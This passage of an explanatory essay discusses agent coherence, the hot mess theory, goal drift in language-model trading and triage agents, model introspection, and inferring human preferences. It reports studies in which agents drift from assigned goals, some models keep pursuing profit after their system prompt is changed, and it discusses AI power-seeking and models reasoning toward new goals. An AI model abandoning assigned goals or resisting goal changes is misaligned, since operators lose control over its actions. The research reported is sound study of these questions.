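She can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The policy could cause trouble only if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would not have let that happen.

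An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences, avoid every money pump of this kind and still not be an expected utility maximiser. Bales suspects that completeness still holds for his purposes, since he asks only whether an agent's behaviour fits the expected utility formula, not how the agent decides. But Thornley's agent chooses between the egg and the album partly based on what it has already given up, and someone who predicts its behaviour from a single fixed ranking would miss this.

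### Changing preferences

An agent whose preferences change can also pay to end up back where it started without anyone exploiting it. Suppose a woman moves from the city to the coast in June and back in September, and pays a removal firm each time. She ends up back in the city with less money, but she has had a summer by the sea. The agent in the money pump gains nothing from its payments, unless it enjoyed having B and C along the way.

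Changing preferences can still be expensive. Suppose Nora gives up music for a month, sells her cello for 500, and buys it back for 800 when her interest returns, losing 300. If she had foreseen the change, she would have kept the cello, even if she cared only about money that month, because selling it would lead her to spend more later. She is vulnerable mainly to a dealer who can predict her preferences better than she can.

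An agent could also avoid such losses by preventing its preferences from changing, as the argument for goal-content integrity predicts. But foresight is often enough to avoid them, so the risk of exploitation alone does not force an agent to make its goals permanent.

### The hot mess theory

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be", which he calls the hot mess theory. He observed that people seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. Requiring every action to serve one goal is a severe constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

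To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) recruited 14 acquaintances who had doctorates or were working towards them, and who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and another six sorted them by coherence. He asked the coherence group how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and randomised the list's starting order.

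When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent within each of three categories: living creatures (including people), organisations and machine learning models. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critical summary, the correlation was strong for creatures and models and moderate for organisations. The pattern was less simple across categories, because raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this difference, since greater intelligence persists only if animals use it to survive and reproduce.

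The survey measured opinions, and he called it a pilot study. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. He also acknowledged that people may find intelligent animals incoherent because they can't follow what the animals are doing. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but have plans that are harder to recognise.

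Readers discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* found other problems. Raters may have confused coherence with simplicity. An oak tree is easier to describe than a rat, but a thirsty rat, unlike a thirsty oak, can learn to press a lever for water, so the rat is arguably the better example of an agent pursuing a goal. The choice of organisations could also have created a negative correlation between cleverness and single-mindedness. Either quality may make an organisation well known, and few become well known with neither. Famous organisations that lack one will therefore tend to have the other, even if the two are unrelated among organisations in general.

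The survey is very weak evidence that intelligence reduces coherence. Bales gives a better reason to take the idea seriously. He cites research by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, according to which many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility while people violate them in various ways. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between outcomes, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. With 3 options, there is only one group of three among which preferences could be circular, but with 10 options there are 120 such groups, and with 100 there are 161,700. Greater intelligence might also help an agent find and correct its inconsistencies, so this argument doesn't settle which effect is larger. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) have since measured language models rather than relying on opinions.

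Sohl-Dickstein concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman consistency. But he noted that an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Its effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40.

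His critics pointed out that the US Congress passes laws that bind millions of people, even though the raters put it among the least coherent organisations. People may be less coherent than amoebas, yet they kill vast numbers of amoebas when they clean with bleach. Incoherence could make a powerful AI less likely to carry out one long plan against humanity and still leave it dangerous.

### Inconsistency as an adaptation

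Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the apparent inconsistency of people and other organisms is "not a bug, but a feature". Evolution has given them many separate mechanisms for choosing between actions, which he calls vicarious selectors because they do in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by killing the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before swallowing any poison. Pain, fear, curiosity and social norms work similarly. Different situations trigger different selectors, and no mechanism combines their results into a single score.

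An animal approaching food may flee when it hears a twig crack, because its fear outweighs its hunger. A hungry dieter eats without restraint and remembers the diet only when less hungry. Heylighen thinks this flexibility keeps intelligence adaptive, and adds that competing selectors keep one another from going to extremes.

However, a fixed utility function could produce much of this behaviour, because escape is worth more when a predator may be near. It could also produce people's switching between tasks. The dieter is a better example of inconsistency if they still think, while eating, that they ought to stop. Evolution may have favoured the mechanisms that produce such lapses because they usually work well, but that doesn't mean the lapses themselves are useful.

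Heylighen also argues that no agent could maximise a utility function in the real world, because there are too many possible futures to compare. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows around $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences of moves. He is right that exact maximisation is impossible in such cases, but chess programs beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences. An agent can therefore pursue one goal very effectively with approximate methods. It is an open question how well such methods would work in the real world, which is much less predictable than a chessboard.

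### Competing heuristics

Training might make an AI resemble Heylighen's organisms. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses, as an objection to its own position, the view that a future AI's behaviour would come from many heuristics, or rules of thumb, that compete for control and become active in different contexts. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions tend to bring reward in which situations. The reward changes the system during training, but the system need not come to want it. A delivery robot might learn to pick up parcels, stop near people and return to its charger when its battery runs low, without having any overall goal of delivering as many parcels as possible.

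Such an agent might seek power less persistently than a maximiser would, because any wish for power would have to compete with its other tendencies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it could still plan. "Model-free" describes how the system learns, and a neural network trained this way may learn to plan internally. They expect any general intelligence to be able to plan, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems. An agent that can plan will be able to see that money, influence and continued operation would help it with many tasks.

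They add that an AI could be dangerous even without planning. Training selects useful heuristics, and gaining resources or control is useful in many situations. Many people would probably take control of humanity if they could do so securely, even though people are not perfectly consistent maximisers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that such an agent may be less drawn to extreme forms of power-seeking, and say that researchers still need to test this in complex environments. This probably depends largely on how long one tendency stays in control. Nora can waste an evening without giving up her career plan, because her ambition returns the next day. If an AI's goals returned as reliably, it could carry out a long plan to gain power despite frequent lapses. If each new context gave it different goals, it would be more likely to abandon the plan halfway, though it could still do harm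 with plans short enough to finish.

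## Goal drift, self-knowledge and inconsistency measured in language models

Experiments on language models can test whether a system with many learned tendencies keeps to one goal. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and can give it tools so that it works as an agent. Researchers can run the same agent many times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

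The word "goal" can mean several things here:

- An instruction, such as "maximise profits". Developers usually put it in the system prompt, the text that tells a model what to do before a conversation or task begins.
- A trained tendency, such as agreeing with users or preferring risky bets. It has no written form that anyone could look up.
- Whatever best explains the model's behaviour. If an agent with orders to maximise profits starts buying solar shares whenever someone complains about pollution, an observer might say that its goal is to please whoever complained.

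An agent can depart from its instructions without losing a goal in either of the other two senses. For example, it may have had a stronger tendency to please people all along.

### Drift in a simulated trading firm

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and bought or sold shares. Its system prompt set the goal, which was either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Every available share served one of these goals at the expense of the other.

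The agent also received news and emails that pushed it towards the other goal. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might read that a pension fund needed better returns. None of the messages instructed it to change its goal. If it began to drift, it received articles praising the firm's new direction.

The score for drift through actions compares each run with a baseline run without pressure:

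$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_e$ is the fraction of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that suited its assigned goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same fraction in the baseline run. If the agent invested 80% of its money this way in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. The maximum score is 1.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profits, the models drifted severely, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in all four.

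The effect of this wording suggests that some of the drift came from how the agents interpreted their instructions. A human manager who received the same emails might reasonably conclude that the firm's owners had changed their minds, and buy different shares while still trying to do what the owners wanted.

A second experiment tested whether a means could turn into an end, as Wang expects to happen in NARS. The agent had to pursue profits until the firm was large enough, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. This experiment added a score for drift through inaction, which measured how far the agent failed to sell the polluting shares it had bought earlier. Drift grew with the length of the profit-making phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the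 pieces of text that models process), but in the hardest runs it kept a few shares that it should have sold.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with a single long message that repeated one token. The instruction was just as far from the later decisions as before, but in most cases the models drifted much less. The researchers then kept the original messages to the agent and replaced its replies with meaningless sentences. Drift rose with the number of these replies, apparently because the models continued the pattern. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it is only a plausible guess. If it is right, an agent can keep pursuing profit because its record is full of profitable trades, without having come to value profit.

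### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a more explicit system prompt. They used a score that can return to zero if an agent corrects itself:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

$B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in shares that suit the assigned goal at step $t$, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in other shares, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in shares that suit the goal and 30% in other shares scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$.

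With profit as the goal, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 steps of pressure. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted over 30 steps, and gave it the full record of the older model's actions. In a third test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions.

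| Model | Alone under pressure | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After its system prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Kept to the goal | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | Kept to the goal | Some drift | Kept pursuing profit |
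| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Kept to the goal | Usually identified the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Kept to the goal | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept to the goal | Continued the drift | Kept pursuing profit |

The takeover test used the record of a single run by GPT-4o mini, so other records might give different results. When Menon and colleagues combined a takeover with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but kept the old ones. People also hold on to failing projects for too long, but a model that keeps its old shares may just be following the record it was given.

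The models that kept pursuing profit after the prompt changed seem to show goal-content integrity, or resistance to being given a new goal, but they may not have registered the change, or may have followed the earlier trades. The experiment does not show that they foresaw what the new goal would make them do and resisted it for that reason.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models resist drift because they rank the system prompt above messages from users. When the two contradicted each other, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, although it had drifted badly after the takeover. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user. Obedience to the system prompt was therefore a poor predictor of which models would drift.

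In another simulation, the agent ordered the queue in an emergency department and was instructed to put insured patients first. The pressure came from the administration's messages and from patient deaths, since critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models resisted this pressure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did not. The drift score counts any move towards treating the sickest patients first as a failure, whether the model lost track of its instruction or gave a good reason to reject it. Only the second case would resemble a person who decides that a goal is not worth having.

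### Herd's argument about reflection

In these experiments, someone else supplied the pressure to depart from the goal. Seth Herd, who previously worked in psychology and neuroscience, argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* that a capable model could reach a new view of its goals by reasoning. He imagines a helpful agent comparing reviews of a product:

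1. It finishes sorting the reviews and asks why it was doing so. The answer is that it wanted to evaluate the product.
2. It asks why it was evaluating the product. The answer is that a user requested it.
3. It asks why it does what users request. Its instructions don't answer this, because its tendency to follow them comes from training.
4. It examines its own behaviour and forms a theory about what it is ultimately trying to do.

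The model might reach a harmless conclusion, such as that its goal is to follow instructions. It might also conclude that it has only ever continued the preceding text, or that protecting people from harm matters more than obeying them. Herd argues that several goals could explain the same good behaviour in training but recommend different actions in new situations.

Herd accepts that giving up a goal rarely helps to achieve it, but argues that an agent unsure of its goal has good reason to find out what it is, just as it would clarify a vague request. In human terms, such an agent discovers its own goal opacity and then acts on what it thinks it has found.

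Herd expects training to discourage this only weakly. An agent that abandons its task halfway gets no reward, so it learns not to. Once it stops abandoning tasks in training, the pressure against doing so disappears, and a new situation might give it a stronger reason to reconsider. He adds that people who rethink their values still have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which language models lack.

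Reasoning about a goal may leave it intact. A person can understand why she gets thirsty and remain thirsty. Developers train models so heavily to follow instructions that this goal may be similarly hard for a model to give up. But hunger strikers refuse food while still hungry, so a goal adopted by reasoning can override a drive without removing it.

Herd found no experiments that directly tested his argument as of September 2025. The closest was a 2024 study in which Lucassen and colleagues examined whether models moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal above it. He also cites conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. Those conversations show that a model's stated goals can change, but users had often prompted the self-examination, and the model may have been playing a part. Herd's own long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1 has the same weakness,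 since he had to lead the model through much of the reasoning.

### Describing a trained tendency

Whether reflection would give a model an accurate view of its goals depends on how well it can describe itself. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour to them. When asked, the models could describe it, for instance by stating that the code they wrote was insecure.

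In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests with models that anyone can download. They made very small changes to a single layer of each model and measured how often the model's answers showed awareness of the trained behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Model | Self-aware answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles over safe ones | Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
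| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 85% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" without saying it first | Gemma 2 27B | 66% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" in the same way | Gemma 2 27B | 56% |

For the first behaviour, the researchers asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. They found that adding one fixed pattern to the network's internal activity could produce almost the same self-descriptions as the training did. The patterns were specific to each behaviour. One taken from the training on gambles produced the right description of insecure code at most 22% of the time.

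These high success rates may not reflect self-knowledge. Training the model to choose risky gambles could strengthen everything in the network related to risk, which would make it both take more risks and answer "risk" when asked about its preferences. A useful control would be to ask the same model what other people prefer. If it also described them as risk-seeking, its answers about itself would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

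### Comparing a model with an outsider

A stricter test is whether a model can accurately report something about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Nisbett and Wilson had used similar logic when they compared people's explanations of their own judgements with observers' guesses.

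Each model had to predict a feature of an answer it had not yet given, such as the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The model had to give its prediction without first writing out any reasoning.

The models were bad at this at first. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same examples. They tested both on new kinds of question.

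| Model to be predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

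*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a problem with this method. A model may predict itself better than a differently trained model can, without introspecting, just because the two models differ. Similarly, a person might predict her twin better than a stranger could, without access to her twin's mind. The best comparison would therefore be with a second model almost identical to the first.

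The advantage also disappeared on harder and more useful questions. When models predicted the length of their answers or the main character of a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common result. Binder and colleagues also had Llama and GPT-4o predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user challenged it, a tendency one would want a model to report. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

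Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested access to internal states more directly in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*. He inserted a pattern of activity representing a known concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. They sometimes named the concept, but not reliably. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several later studies. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that this form of introspection is "content-agnostic", meaning a model may detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. An agent with only that ability could report that something was wrong but not what its goals were.

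### Stated goals and actual trades

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show in their choices. Arike and colleagues made a similar comparison by asking each trading agent to state its goal at the end of a run. Another language model judged whether the answer matched the assigned goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Across models, misstated goals were closely correlated with drift.

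The agents that traded for profit tended to say that profit was their goal, which seems to count against goal opacity. But each agent could see the record of its trades, so it could have inferred its goal from that record, as an outsider could, without special access to what had caused the trades. Someone who looks at her cello and concludes that she must love music may be making the same kind of inference.

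In experiments by Menon and colleagues, several models correctly identified the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but still held many of the wrong shares. Some of this mismatch was due to the wording of the system prompt. GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently only when the prompt made clear that it had to use the whole budget, including the money in shares it already owned. Under the vaguer prompt, it may have stated its goal correctly but misunderstood what the goal required.

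### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

Some models also fail to act on what they have worked out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, call this the knowing-doing gap. They studied it in Google's Gemma 2 models with noughts and crosses and with bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines that pay out at unknown rates.

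To do well at a bandit problem, the player has to try machines it knows little about. One standard method gives each machine the score

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is its average payout so far, $n_i$ is how often the player has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. Suppose machine A has paid 0.6 on average over 20 tries, and machine B paid 0.5 on its only try. A scores about 1.15 and B about 2.97, so the player should try B. A model with a knowing-doing gap might write out this calculation correctly and then choose A.

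Schmied and colleagues describe two related failures, greediness (settling too early on the option that has earned the most reward so far) and frequency bias (repeating the action that appears most often in the record). They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on reasoning the models had written, which made the models explore more and narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their actions.

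The knowing-doing gap resembles akrasia in that the model's written reasoning favours one action and the model takes another, but these experiments don't show that the likeness extends beyond behaviour. Akrasia requires a judgement that the other action would be better, and a written recommendation is evidence of that judgement only if similar text normally guides what the model does. If the model has learned to write good explanations and to choose actions as two loosely connected skills, it may have no such judgement to act against. Nora also feels tempted in the evenings, whereas frequency bias can lead a model to the wrong machine without anything resembling a desire for it.

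### Whether preferences become more coherent

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues examined whether a model's choices across many topics were consistent with one another, whereas the knowing-doing gap concerns single decisions. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single utility function could account for the answers. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that advanced models have value systems of their own.

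This evidence concerns answers to questions, so it may not contradict the hot mess theory, although it seems to. A model that ranks outcomes consistently in a survey may not pursue its highest-ranked outcome when it has tools and a long task. The difference between stating a goal and pursuing it can be large, since some of the trading agents named their goal correctly but pursued it badly.

Critics also object that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. Suppose a model ranks three charities A, B, C when asked which it would fund first, but C, A, B when asked which it would be sorriest to see close. Each ranking fits a utility function perfectly, but no single function fits both. Researchers who used only one wording would find the model coherent and miss the conflict. *Utility Engineering* is therefore better evidence that capable models answer a given kind of question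 consistently than that they have stable values.

People's choices also depend on wording. But a person who answers inconsistently still has needs and commitments that last between surveys, and these give some reason to ask which answer reflects what she cares about. It is less clear that a language model has anything comparable that would make one of its rankings the real one.

### Systematic and random error

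To test the hot mess theory on language models, Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Their measure of incoherence is the random share of all the errors over a set of questions:

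$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a share of 1 means its errors are entirely random. Here are three invented models that each answer a question four times. The right answer is 10.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
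| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula that works with probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

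The random share of error rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but a larger share of their error was random.

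This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer on attempts that have already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models more room to reason, the random share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. Averaging $E$ independent answers cuts the variance to $1/E$ of the original and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this method, because it usually can't repeat an action and average the results.

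Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the random share of error fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The random share can rise even when a larger model is more accurate. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the total error falls from 10 to 3, but the random share rises from 40% to 67%. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than how to keep moving towards it.

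Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what the developers wanted. They acknowledge that if training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often a capable model would acquire a bad goal and keep to it.

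Random error is also a poor measure of inconsistent pursuit. A student who answers a hard chemistry question differently on different days may want the right answer every time but not know what it is. The trading agents that identified their goal but kept the wrong shares are closer to inconsistent pursuit in people, because they had the information they needed. Even so, a researcher would have to rule out that an agent had misunderstood its instructions before concluding that it had acted against a goal it still held.

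## Inferring the goals of people who misjudge or fail to follow them

A machine meant to serve a person has to work out what she wants from evidence that may conflict. Suppose Nora has an AI assistant that manages her diary, and she says she plays music for its own sake. If the assistant goes by what she says, it will book her into a quartet that never performs, and she will refuse. If it goes by what she does, it will keep her evenings free for television. If it goes by what she will endorse in five years, it will be relying on goals that its own bookings helped to shape. Goal opacity makes her words unreliable evidence of what she wants, and inconsistent pursuit does the same to her actions. Because she may also revise her goals, it is unclear whether the assistant should serve her current goals or her later ones.

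### Working back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for inferring rewards from behaviour. It could help to model how people and animals learn, and it could give a machine a reward to pursue in their place. A learned reward can guide a machine in unfamiliar situations, where copying people is little help. For example, a self-driving car that has learned how drivers weigh speed against safety can apply this at a junction where it has never seen anyone drive.

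To work backwards, the machine needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person makes choice $c$, and $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of that choice. When $\beta$ is 0 she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best option more reliably. The rule allows only random mistakes, and mistakes that lose more expected utility are rarer.

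Suppose a woman on a diet sets out for a vegetarian café every day, but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead on 8 days out of 10. She regrets it each time. With $\beta = 1$, the rule implies that $\exp(U_{\text{doughnut}} - U_{\text{café}}) = 8/2$, so the doughnuts' estimated utility is about 1.4 higher than the café's. An assistant that acted on this estimate would order doughnuts for her. After 1,000 days and 800 doughnuts, the estimate is the same but much less uncertain. More data doesn't correct it because her errors all go in one direction.

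### Putting the errors into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds false beliefs and present bias into its model of a person. The simulated people walk around a small map to find somewhere to eat. A benefit or cost $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full size, where $k$ measures how strongly the person discounts the future. This discounting has much the same effect as the economists' formula for present bias. Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a step later, so eating a doughnut can be pleasant at first but unpleasant soon afterwards.

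The table uses invented values and $k = 1$. The doughnut shop is three steps from the start, and the café is two steps further on.

| | Doughnut shop | Vegetarian café |
|---|---|---|
| Value on arrival | 10 | 2 |
| Value one step later | −8 | 6 |
| Total without discounting | 2 | 8 |
| How it looks from the start | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| How it looks at the doughnut shop's door | 6.00 | 2.17 |

A naive walker sets out for the café without foreseeing that she will stop for doughnuts at a shop on the way. A sophisticated walker foresees that she would stop, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

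An observer can therefore learn more from the route than from the meal. In one example by Evans and colleagues, the map has two branches of the same doughnut shop. The walker passes the nearer branch, heads for the café and gives in at the second branch. Someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch. The program compares many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and randomness, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. By this calculation, the walker is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

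People's goals are harder to infer when their beliefs may be wrong. If a walker takes the long way round to the café, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. The program keeps both explanations open until it has more evidence.

In another example, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that did not account for present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated her visit to the café as noise.

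Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They showed 120 people episodes in which a walker seemed to prefer the café, and then showed them a route. People found it most plausible that the walker had given in to temptation or, for the longer route, avoided it. Another 71 people explained a route in their own words without seeing the earlier episodes. Their three leading explanations for each route matched the program's, and both ranked false beliefs and differences between the restaurants ahead of temptation.

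Agreement was less impressive for the walker who chose doughnuts twice. Of 50 people, 27 thought she preferred the café, a majority that could easily be due to chance. Human judgement is also a doubtful standard, because observers can share a mistaken theory of why people act. Evans and colleagues called for other ways to evaluate such programs.

The method handles inconsistent pursuit better than goal opacity. A simulated walker can be wrong about which shops are open or what she will do later, but not about what she values.

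### Inferring goals from flawed plans

People also plan badly without being tempted. A guest who walks to a locked door, tries the handle and goes back for the key probably wants something behind the door. A program that assumes perfect planning could not easily account for the first trip, because a perfect planner who wanted to get through the door would have fetched the key first.

Programmers could list every known bias and add each to the model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an incomplete list would lead to wrong inferences. They favour resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time and thought. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. Later programs therefore model people as thinking only so far ahead, and infer goals even from plans that fail. This approach should work well for the guest, who saved effort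 by not checking for a key, but it less clearly explains the dieter, who may have thought about doughnuts all morning.

Other researchers have tried to measure the errors themselves. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers a person's biases, as well as what she wants, from her behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human error assume that the way a person acts stays fixed over time, and studies people who are still learning what they prefer. A student who tries a new café every day for a month may have clear tastes by the end, but her early choices reveal little about them.

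### Same behaviour, opposite goals

All of these methods assume something about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn this from behaviour too. They supposed that the machine was given a person's policy $\pi$, which specifies exactly what she would do in every situation. The machine then has to split $\pi$ into a reward $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

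Any reward is consistent with a person's behavior when paired with some planner. Even if the dieter's only goal were to see penguins, a planner that was bad enough at achieving it could lead her to the doughnut shop every day. Observing her in new situations doesn't rule this out, because the planner can include whatever mistakes would produce her behavior there.

The most striking case pairs a rational person with an exactly anti-rational one who has the opposite goal. The table reuses the undiscounted totals from the doughnut example.

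| | Rational person | Anti-rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the café | 8 | −8 |
| Value of the doughnut shop | 2 | −2 |
| Rule for choosing | Take the highest value | Take the lowest value |
| Choice | Café | Café |

The two behave identically everywhere, yet a machine that helped one would be doing the worst possible thing for the other. The same trick works for a person with any mixture of biases. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

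$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

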